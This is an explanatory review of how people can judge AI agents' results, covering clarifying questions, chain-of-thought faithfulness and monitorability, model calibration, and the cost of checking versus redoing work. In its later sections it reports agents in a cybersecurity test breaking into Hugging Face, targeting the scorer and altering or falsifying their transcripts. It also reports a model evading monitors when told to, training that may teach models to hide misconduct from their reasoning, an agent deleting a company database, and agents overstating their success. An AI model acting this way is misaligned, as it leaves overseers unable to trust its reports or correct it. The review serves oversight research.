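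The results support asking about the goal as early as possible, but they don't give users a general reason to keep quiet about a misreading they notice late. Late answers do waste work. In the simulated office, when a message arrived 90% of the way through the task, up to 22% of what agents had already done did not appear in sessions where agents had the full request.

### How often models ask

Coding agents such as Claude Code already stop to ask questions, but usage data can't show which questions they should have asked and didn't. Benchmarks can show this because the researchers know what information they removed from the tasks.

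Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions in 100 office sessions each. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is an odd label because every task lacked some information and the model asked about it in only about half of its sessions. Without the warning, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet might have asked less.

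*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the collection these task variants came from, shows that the same model can ask often in one kind of work and rarely in another. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and each solved 32 more tasks out of 100 when it could ask. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions per session, so some of them probably weren't needed. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 22 more tasks out of 100. Sonnet asked in only 11% and solved no more than it did when it couldn't ask.

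Models also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When the prompt described a busy executive and said to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, Sonnet asked 124. The number of questions fell by more than half but the benefit fell by only about a third, so Sonnet was somewhat able to pick the questions that mattered.

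Vague requests can be more dangerous than incomplete ones. Pu and colleagues found that agents often guessed confidently but wrongly what phrases such as "the file" meant, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks with several gaps each, usually three to five, and an agent must settle all of them to pass. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Opus asked about 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would cover all four in 14% of attempts, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Much of the drop could therefore come from needing several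 good questions in the same attempt.

The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions. Its score combines precision, here the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and settles four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, for a score of 14.5%.

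An agent can't ask every useful question at the start. When Opus could read only the task description, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database may look complete until the agent finds that nothing defines "quick". The agent could therefore examine the data first, then ask about what is missing before it starts writing the query.

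### Rules that nobody mentioned

A missing goal usually stops an agent eventually, but a missing rule may not. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. Each task had a full version and six versions with vague or missing information. They ran every model with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs.

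| What the request left out | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the request omitted the constraints, agents completed as many tasks as they did with the full request, but they broke a rule in every completed task, for example by using data the user wanted left alone. A user couldn't accept such a result, even if it seems unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never saw.

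Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. No user answered their questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same model's average result on the full request. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. A user who cares about a constraint should state it in the request, because the agent probably won't ask.

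### Questions that people can answer

A question about something important is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from software bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer but the shortened one didn't. This is an approximation, since a real user may know more or less than the original report contains.

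Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run:

| Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|
| Can you share the error log? | In what order do the internal components run? |
| Which version of Python are you using? | What is the best version? |
| Can you give a ten-line example of the fault? | Can you describe the whole system? |
| What happens when you run this test? | What would happen if you rewrote the code? |

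Details of the error, such as the message on the screen, seemed to help the agent most, although the results were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information firmly. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable.

### Training models to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters whose only job is to ask questions before another model starts the repair. During training, each set of questions received a reward that averaged four scores:

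*r* = ¼ (*r*_new + *r*_specific + *r*_answerable + *r*_relevant)

A set of questions earned higher scores when the report didn't already contain the answers, when the questions weren't generic or repetitive, when the user could answer them, and when they asked for the kinds of information that help most. A set that did badly on one of the early scores received nothing for the later ones, so the model couldn't earn a high reward by asking easy questions whose answers it already had.

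The repair model succeeded on 22.4% of 250 shortened reports without questions, and on 41.6% when given the full reports. It succeeded on 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three repairs. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1, so CLARITI's main advantage was saving the user's time. By the paper's measure, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. CLARITI also asks all its questions before work begins, so it can't ask about gaps that appear later.

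CLEAT, the system by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, learns the value of a question from what happens next. From the same point in a conversation, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The difference between the average results is the value of the question:

*g* = average result after asking − average result after going ahead

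Measuring the value of a question only from sessions in which the agent asked it would count successes that would have happened anyway. That value also changes as the agent learns, since a better agent may make better use of an answer or manage without it, so CLEAT keeps measuring it throughout training. A small 4-billion-parameter model trained with CLEAT succeeded on 63.7% of a set of travel tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method.

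Trinh and colleagues also report that training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve its Ask-F1 score helped it solve more tasks, and that what it learned from one kind of work carried over to another. Failing to ask therefore seems to result partly from how models are trained. All three papers trained fairly small models, so it is less clear how much the largest ones would gain.

### Premises the agent doesn't doubt

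The formula for the value of a question uses the agent's own probabilities. If the agent is certain of a false premise, it expects that asking about the premise would change nothing, so the formula gives the question no value. The lodging agent wrote "2 nights" as a fact, so it would have had no reason to ask about it, however minor the interruption.

Training models to ask clarifying questions has also helped less with false premises than with missing information. CLEAT's training raised the share of correct answers from 38.7% to 48.4% on requests with missing information, and from 57.2% to 61.3% on requests containing a false premise. On the false-premise requests, CLEAT's lead over the best alternative method was smaller than the variation between training runs. The trained agent resolved every false premise in about half of these tasks.

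Another model, or a rule that every premise must have a source, could flag a claim the agent doesn't doubt, but someone would still have to ask the user about it without suggesting an answer. A user who has never seen the listing could easily say yes to "I'm taking $317 as the price for both nights, is that all right?" The trace would then show that the user had confirmed the price, and a later reviewer might not check it again. Asking "Does $317 cover one night or both?" makes it clearer that somebody needs to check.

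### Real users and simulated ones

The users who answered questions in these experiments were programs that had the missing information. Real people may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question, or may reply hours later. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave all the relevant information at the start and cooperated even when the agent made mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found large differences from real users.

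Simulated users may make leading questions look safer than they are. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one simulator based on a GPT model disputed the assistant's claims mainly when they were wrong, and even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. A real user who shares an assistant's mistake can't correct it. The other three simulators behaved more like real users, so the problem depends partly on which simulator researchers choose.

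### Errors that come from somewhere else

Asking the user questions helps least when the request was clear and the agent went wrong later. Many of the faults in the Villanova study were wrong decisions by agents that already had enough information, so an answer from the user would have added nothing new. In the travel session, the false premise came from a search result that the user had never seen. Asking about it could have helped only if the user then looked up the price, which the agent could have done itself.

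## Whether the written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A reviewer could find the false premise in the travel session because the lodging agent had written "$317 for 2 nights" in a note that later steps used. If the note had made no difference and the agents had chosen Lefferts Garden for a reason none of them wrote down, the reviewer would have corrected the price and believed the plan was repaired, but the cause of the choice would have remained.

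People who favour reviewing the record assume that its premises affected the answer in the way they appear to have, while those who favour judging the result don't need this assumption, because the price on a booking page is the same whatever the agent wrote. Much of their disagreement is therefore about faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer.

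Monitorability is whether a person or another model can use the text to detect something in particular, such as an error or an attempt to cheat. It differs from faithfulness because an incomplete account of a model's reasoning can still reveal a mistake, and a complete account can be too technical for the reader to judge.

### Three gaps between the text and the cause

A model can use information without writing it down. The lodging agent wrote "2 nights" but not why it read the price that way, so a reader can't tell what led to the guess.

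A stated reason can also have no effect on the answer. If the agent had praised the apartment's location but would have chosen the cheapest listing wherever it was, correcting a mistake about the location would not change the plan.

Users may not see the original reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw text, the summary that some companies release in its place, and the explanation shown in a user interface. Summarising can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw text said "this may be a nightly price" and the summary said "lodging costs $317", the user wouldn't see the phrase most worth checking. Li and colleagues studied only raw text and activity inside the network, so they don't know how often summaries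 cause this problem.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness checks whether a model's explanation mentions an influence researchers planted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

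In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint was followed by a switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

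These models still improved on older ones in some tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. The study used only one kind of hint, on one test of general knowledge.

A hint study gives good evidence that a model left something out, because the researchers know what changed the answer. It is less informative about long sessions, because a model can take a hint in a single step without writing anything, but adding up forty prices that way is harder.

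### Changing the text and looking inside the network

Another test changes the reasoning and asks the model to continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If removing the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored that step. But it may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as the manager agent corrected the food allowance in the travel session. Such a correction would be a poor reason to call the model's reasoning unfaithful.

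Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with activity inside the network. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tracks when a model's answer becomes detectable in this activity and when it appears in the text. If the answer is detectable after the first paragraph and doesn't change, the later paragraphs may have contributed little to it.

A model's written reasoning is hard to check against its internal activity. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse 200 pieces of computer code for security flaws, then fed its reasoning back to it and recorded its internal activity. Simple classifiers could detect from this activity whether the reasoning contained a particular step, such as naming a vulnerability. But the model was reading the reasoning during the recording, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well. The result doesn't show that the written steps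 produced the answer.

A stronger test is to interfere with the activity. When the researchers suppressed the pattern associated with naming a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing five random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is some evidence that the stated step and the answer share a cause, though with so few cases the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.051).

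### Text that is available but hard to judge

In the same study, three OpenAI models acted as a jury. They saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the DeepSeek model's analyses, their verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Of the 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the jury judged only 4 incorrect.

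In one case, the jury accepted a model's incorrect claim that null characters hidden inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The claim was wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury had enough information to see this. Two people given the same information agreed moderately well with each other, so the task was difficult but possible.

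A monitor can also succeed without the reasoning. In Li and colleagues' second study, a model correctly distinguished answers that had changed because of a hint from answers that hadn't, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. To show that reading the reasoning is useful, researchers have to compare it with a check that doesn't use the reasoning.

### Do people see which steps mattered?

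A reviewer who reads a trace forms an idea of how one step led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether such ideas are correct.

They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple school mathematics problems, and treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether a step depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off the model's randomness, so only the deletion could change the result. In their notation, the target step *s*ₜ depends on the candidate step *s*꜀ if

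*M*(*q*, *s*₁, ..., *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁, ..., *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

where *q* is the problem, *M* gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no mistakes.

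Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a problem, the model's reasoning up to a highlighted target sentence, and four earlier sentences marked as options. Removing exactly one of the four would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target, and participants had to choose which one. They also saw how the new sentence would begin, and they could earn a bonus for doing well.

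In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options include a sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, but the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead begins a sentence about what it should find first.

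| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| All participants | 29% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 20.9% |

On Qwen's reasoning, people did worse than random guessing, so their expectations misled them. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, but it was right only 40% of the time. Agreement between reviewers about how the parts of a trace are connected is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

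The experiment gives less reason to doubt ordinary review than a reader might conclude from these numbers. In the sprint example, the model could do without the sentence containing the facts because they were still in the problem. The deletion test identifies which sentence the model needs to produce the next one, so it misses a fact that appears twice. In the travel session, deleting the first "$317" note might not have changed anything later, because the agents had copied the price elsewhere, but the price would still have been the false premise. A change to the next sentence also need not change the final answer, and both models solved all these problems correctly.

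Levy and colleagues still give reviewers a reason to check whether a step that seems to follow from the one before it actually uses that step's figure or source. In the interface studies, people similarly accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

### Hard work has to be written down

The best reply to these results is that most of them come from tasks a model could do without writing anything. A standard language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, and the last layer's result can reach the first layers of the next pass only through the word just written. If a calculation has more successive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, such as a running total, and read them back, so the written results are part of the calculation.

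In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can easily leave out a professor's hint, but it is much harder to leave out the steps of a long calculation and still get the right result. On this view, the hint studies provide little evidence about a session with 200 steps, where the written record should be most informative.

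The argument is even stronger for teams of agents. In the travel session, the planner had no access to the activity inside the lodging agent's network. It got the price from the shared notes, which a reviewer can read. The planner could have ignored the notes, but its budget contained the same number, which is good evidence that it used them.

Much of an agent's trace, such as its logged tool calls, isn't reasoning. If the log is accurate, a reviewer can check the agent's claims against those calls, regardless of what caused the agent to make the claims.

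But a model that has to write down its calculation can still leave out an assumption. The lodging agent needed to record a price so that others could add it up. It didn't need to record that the search result didn't say what the price covered, because reading the price as a total took only one small inference. False premises are often small inferences like this. Long written work should therefore make it easier to find where a wrong number was used, but the reviewer may still have to compare that number with its source to learn that it was a guess.

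### Whether newer models need the text less

How much reasoning a model has to write out depends on its design and abilities, and both are changing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and said the model can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though it still found the model's reasoning readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

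OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the model has more control over its written reasoning than the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, consistent with the argument from necessity. OpenAI also notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

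A model that gives a user a wrong itinerary usually isn't trying to evade detection, so these tests don't show that Astra's traces are worse for finding honest mistakes. Astra's increased ability to reason without writing is more relevant, because a single line in the trace could then follow from a longer chain of unwritten inference.

Press reports have linked this to a "looped transformer", a design that reuses some of its layers to allow more computation before each word. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

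Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable. If developers penalise a model for writing about misconduct, it may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct while continuing it. It could similarly learn to leave out doubts, such as "this may be a nightly price", if reviewers approve confident text more readily, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Outsiders can't easily follow the trend. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators:

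- whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour monitors miss
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone.

At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has reported each indicator, but no company has reported all five. The companies mostly use their own private tests, so their scores can't be compared directly.

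### Asking the model why it went wrong

Users who find an error often ask the model to explain it, as the founder of PocketOS did after an agent deleted his company's database. The model answers by reading what remains of the session and writing new text. If the software has removed the earlier reasoning, the model has less evidence about the cause than someone who reads the full trace.

A model reviewing its own reasoning may have one advantage over an outside reader, because processing the same text again should recreate much of the same internal activity. That activity may contain information about what produced the answer. But a convincing explanation doesn't show that the model used this information.

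Some evidence suggests that explanations can be more than plausible stories. *Reasoning Theater* cites earlier work which found that models' explanations help people predict what the model will do. This is a useful standard because a user or developer can test the prediction. Suppose the lodging agent says it read $317 as a total because the trip was for two nights. Given the same listing and a four-night trip, it should write "$317 for 4 nights". If it treats the price as nightly instead, the explanation is probably wrong.

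A successful prediction doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself, because another model might read the same trace and make the same prediction. If the model's own explanations predicted 80% of new runs and the other model's predicted 79%, asking the model to explain itself would add almost nothing. A fair test therefore has to include an outside explainer with the same trace.

Until such a test supports a particular model's explanations, they are best used as lists of things to check. They can be useful for this even if the model produced them only by rereading its own notes.

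### Reconstructing motives from 1,300 records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, made an unusually large attempt to find out why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

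Because nobody could read all of this material, the researchers used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents labelled the apparent motives in 100 transcripts, with several labels allowed for each. They found an interest in the software that scored the test in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When they chose one main motive for each transcript, about 60% concerned the scorer and 30% the solutions, though the two were often hard to separate.

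The records also showed that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents put a lot of effort into altering their transcripts, which would make little sense without this belief. Their actions therefore support the reason they gave much better than their written reasoning could alone.

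Agents also often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, which they probably would have left out if they were writing only to look good. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but that is weaker evidence, because the agents could have had such a motive without writing it down, or the analysis could have missed it.

The investigators had no time to check the motive labels carefully. They warned that their analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some transcripts had missing parts, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified, although all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. Tool results are better evidence than prose only if the agent can't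 alter the log.

The most important limit was that the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They could read a stated motive, but they couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changed. Their remit also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that the organisation wants future investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts of the training data.

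### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether written reasoning helps people locate false premises, researchers could plant the premises themselves. They would run long tasks in which they had altered one tool result, for example by deleting "per night" from a hotel listing, and mix these with unaltered runs. Reviewers who didn't know which runs were altered would then look for the error using one of four records:

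| Record | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Actions and tool results only | How much reviewers can find without the reasoning |
| The same, with the raw reasoning | Whether the reasoning adds anything |
| The same, with a summary of the reasoning | How much the summary loses |
| The same, with a plausible explanation written by another model | Whether any fluent account helps as much |

The researchers would then replay each session many times, correcting the premise the reviewer had named in some runs and, for comparison, changing a premise nobody had blamed in others. If the answer changed much more often after the reviewer's correction, the original answer probably depended on the named premise.

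The model should need to write out its reasoning for half the tasks and not for the other half. If the argument from necessity is right, the raw reasoning should help reviewers mainly on the tasks that require it, and should help more than another model's explanation. If reviewers do equally well with the actions alone, developers could give them a shorter record without the reasoning.

The study would need to be much larger than the interface studies with 12 or 14 people. If reviewers found the premise in 50% of sessions without the reasoning and 65% with it, researchers would need about 170 independent reviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need some sessions in which the agent had made its own mistake, because an unwritten assumption, unlike an altered listing, may leave no evidence in the tool results.

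## Deciding whether to rely, check further or start again

A user often has to act on a result without knowing whether the written reasoning shows how the agent reached it. They can accept the result, check it, search the trace for the error, or have the agent redo the work from a point they trust. The best choice depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how many wrong results the check would miss, and how much harm a mistake would do.

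### What a passed check shows

Let *p* be the probability that a result is correct before anyone checks it. Let α be the share of correct results that pass the check, and β the share of wrong results that pass. Out of all results, a share α*p* are correct and pass, and a share β(1 − *p*) are wrong and pass. A result that passes is therefore correct with probability

P(correct | accepted) = α*p* / (α*p* + β(1 − *p*))

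If *p* = 0.8, α = 0.95 and β = 0.4, a pass raises the probability to

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08) ≈ 0.905

Suppose a conclusion has a 0.8 probability of being correct, and a check passes correct conclusions with probability α = 0.95 and wrong ones with probability β = 0.7. A pass then raises the probability that the conclusion is correct only to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.14) ≈ 0.844. If α and β are equal, a pass leaves the probability at 0.8, however long the check took.

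A failed check has a larger effect. With β = 0.4, it lowers the probability that the result is correct to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 25%.

### Comparing the options in hours

Suppose that acting on a wrong result costs 20 hours and a redo that succeeds costs 2. Accepting the result at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours. If the user checks it first, with β = 0.4, there are three possible outcomes:

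- The result is correct and passes (76%), which costs nothing more.
- The result is wrong and passes (8%), which costs 20 hours, or 1.6 on average.
- The result fails the check (16%), and the redo costs 2 hours, or 0.32 on average.

The total is 1.92 hours plus the time for the check. That is 2.08 hours less than accepting at once, so the check pays if it takes under about 2.1 hours. With β = 0.7, the limit is one hour. In general, if a mistake costs *L* and a successful redo costs *R*, the check saves

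(1 − *p*)(1 − β)*L* − [*p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)(1 − β)]*R*

before subtracting the time it takes.

This compares checking with accepting, but not with redoing the work. If a redo always succeeded, the user could skip the check and redo everything in 2 hours, and checking would be better only if it took less than five minutes. But a new attempt can also be wrong. The table shows expected hours with β = 0.4, including a case where the user already suspects an error and *p* is only 0.4.

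| Option | *p* = 0.8, redo always right | *p* = 0.8, redo right 80% of the time | *p* = 0.4, redo right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Check, and redo if it fails | 1.9 + check | 2.6 + check | 7.1 + check |
| Redo at once | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When the user has no particular reason to doubt the result, checking is best if it takes less than about 1.4 hours. Once they suspect an error, redoing the work is better than a check that misses 40% of wrong results, even if the check takes no time.

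### Estimating the inputs

The time needed for a redo is the easiest factor to estimate, because the log of the first session shows how long it ran. The log is a better guide than the agent's own forecast, since agents tended to overestimate their running time in tests on 222 tasks (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026, *AgentTime*).

A user can estimate *p* from the system's record on similar tasks, then lower the estimate if something in the session looks wrong. A small record gives only a rough estimate. If 40 of 50 past results were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

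Measuring α and β requires trying the check on results already known to be right or wrong. Participants using the new Magentic-UI interface accepted all 24 correct answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones, which gives α = 1 and β ≈ 0.46. A single user can rarely run such a test, but they can see whether their choice would change between β = 0.4 and β = 0.7. In the first example, a half-hour check is worth doing at either value.

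The harm a mistake would cause is often the hardest factor to estimate. To estimate it, the user can list what they would do with the result and how long each action would take to undo.

Explanations reduced overreliance in the maze experiments but not in earlier ones, and the effort of checking them may explain the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in the earlier experiments, checking the explanation took nearly as much effort as doing the task.

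Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation is useful only if it lets a person verify the answer. It also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The newer HANSEL study only partly supports the first claim, since direct access to the evidence saved time but didn't clearly improve accuracy.

Fok and Weld also distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. Accepting a result that is 95% likely to be right can be sensible even if the result turns out to be wrong.

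### Can stated confidence direct the checking?

Asking a model how likely its result is to be correct takes almost no time. The answer is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that results rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time, and if it discriminates, meaning that correct results get higher ratings than wrong ones. A user needs calibration to work out expected losses and discrimination to decide which results to check first.

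Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For calibration, they often use expected calibration error (ECE), which groups results by rating and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a test on 100 software repairs. After an agent finished each repair, a separate agent using the same model reviewed it and estimated its chance of success.

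| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good repairs from bad ones. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate improved calibration. The share of failed repairs rated at least 70% was 72% with an ordinary review and 45% with the bug-finding review. A user who accepted every repair rated 70% or more would therefore have a β of 0.72 or 0.45, close to the two values in the examples above. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per repair, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

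Some of this gain came from rating every repair lower. GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so α probably fell too. Simply rescaling that model's ordinary ratings gave much better calibration than the bug-finding review.

Confidence was more useful in long web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of difficult questions. Confidence ratings given with the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.85 but were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34. Flagging every answer rated below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. These averages imply that about 83% of right answers (α) and 24% of wrong answers (β) went unflagged, so an unflagged answer was right about 68% of the time, compared with 38% of all answers.

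Li and colleagues found that none of the signals they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a session. They think this is because agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, agents did so 8.5 times per session on average, so an early rating often concerned an approach the agent later dropped. Ratings were more informative halfway through command-line tasks, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because changes to files limit what an agent can do next. But Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64 at the same point in software repairs, so the command-line result may not hold for coding in general.

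Newer models differ widely in calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated, and its stated confidence covered a wider range.

The difference matters to someone who can check only some answers. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the published figures imply that a person who checked every answer rated below 90 would have checked 37 of Fable's 118 rated answers and found 14 of its 23 errors. With the same rule, they would have checked 5 of Sol's 123 answers and found 4 of its 26 errors. The sample is small, and the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the error counts are probably too high.

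A more detailed estimate can also show where to look. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) breaks the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims and links each to steps in the trace. It then has a model rate each smaller claim and multiplies the ratings. In the paper's example, the agent ran the function it had repaired, which supports the claim that the bug is fixed. But the agent later gave up on running the full test suite, so the fix remains partly unverified, and a reviewer could start with that gap.

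The method had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks, and its best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. It can't help with a claim the model overlooks, and multiplying the ratings assumes that the claims are independent. King and colleagues warn against relying on calibration alone. One of the methods they compared looked well calibrated but was hardly better than chance at telling success from failure.

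Low confidence doesn't always mean a second attempt will help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict whether it would complete household tasks in a text simulation. The training cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and learned much less about which attempts at the same task would fail. If a task is too hard for the agent, a second attempt will probably fail too.

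### When to find the error and when to redo

Finding the error has to save enough later work to justify the search. Suppose that a search takes *s* hours and finds the error with probability *f*, a repair takes *k* hours, and the user has the work redone for *R* hours if the search fails. Searching costs less than redoing at once if

*s* < *f*(*R* − *k*)

If the user has a 40% chance of finding the error, a repair takes 15 minutes and a redo takes 2 hours, searching saves time on average only if it takes less than 42 minutes. *LongRCA Bench*'s annotators usually took 30 to 40 minutes per session, so a search of that length would save little time. If the redo took 20 hours, a search of nearly eight hours could save time. This calculation makes searching look better than it is, because it assumes the user can tell when they have found the right error and that a repair works as well as a redo.

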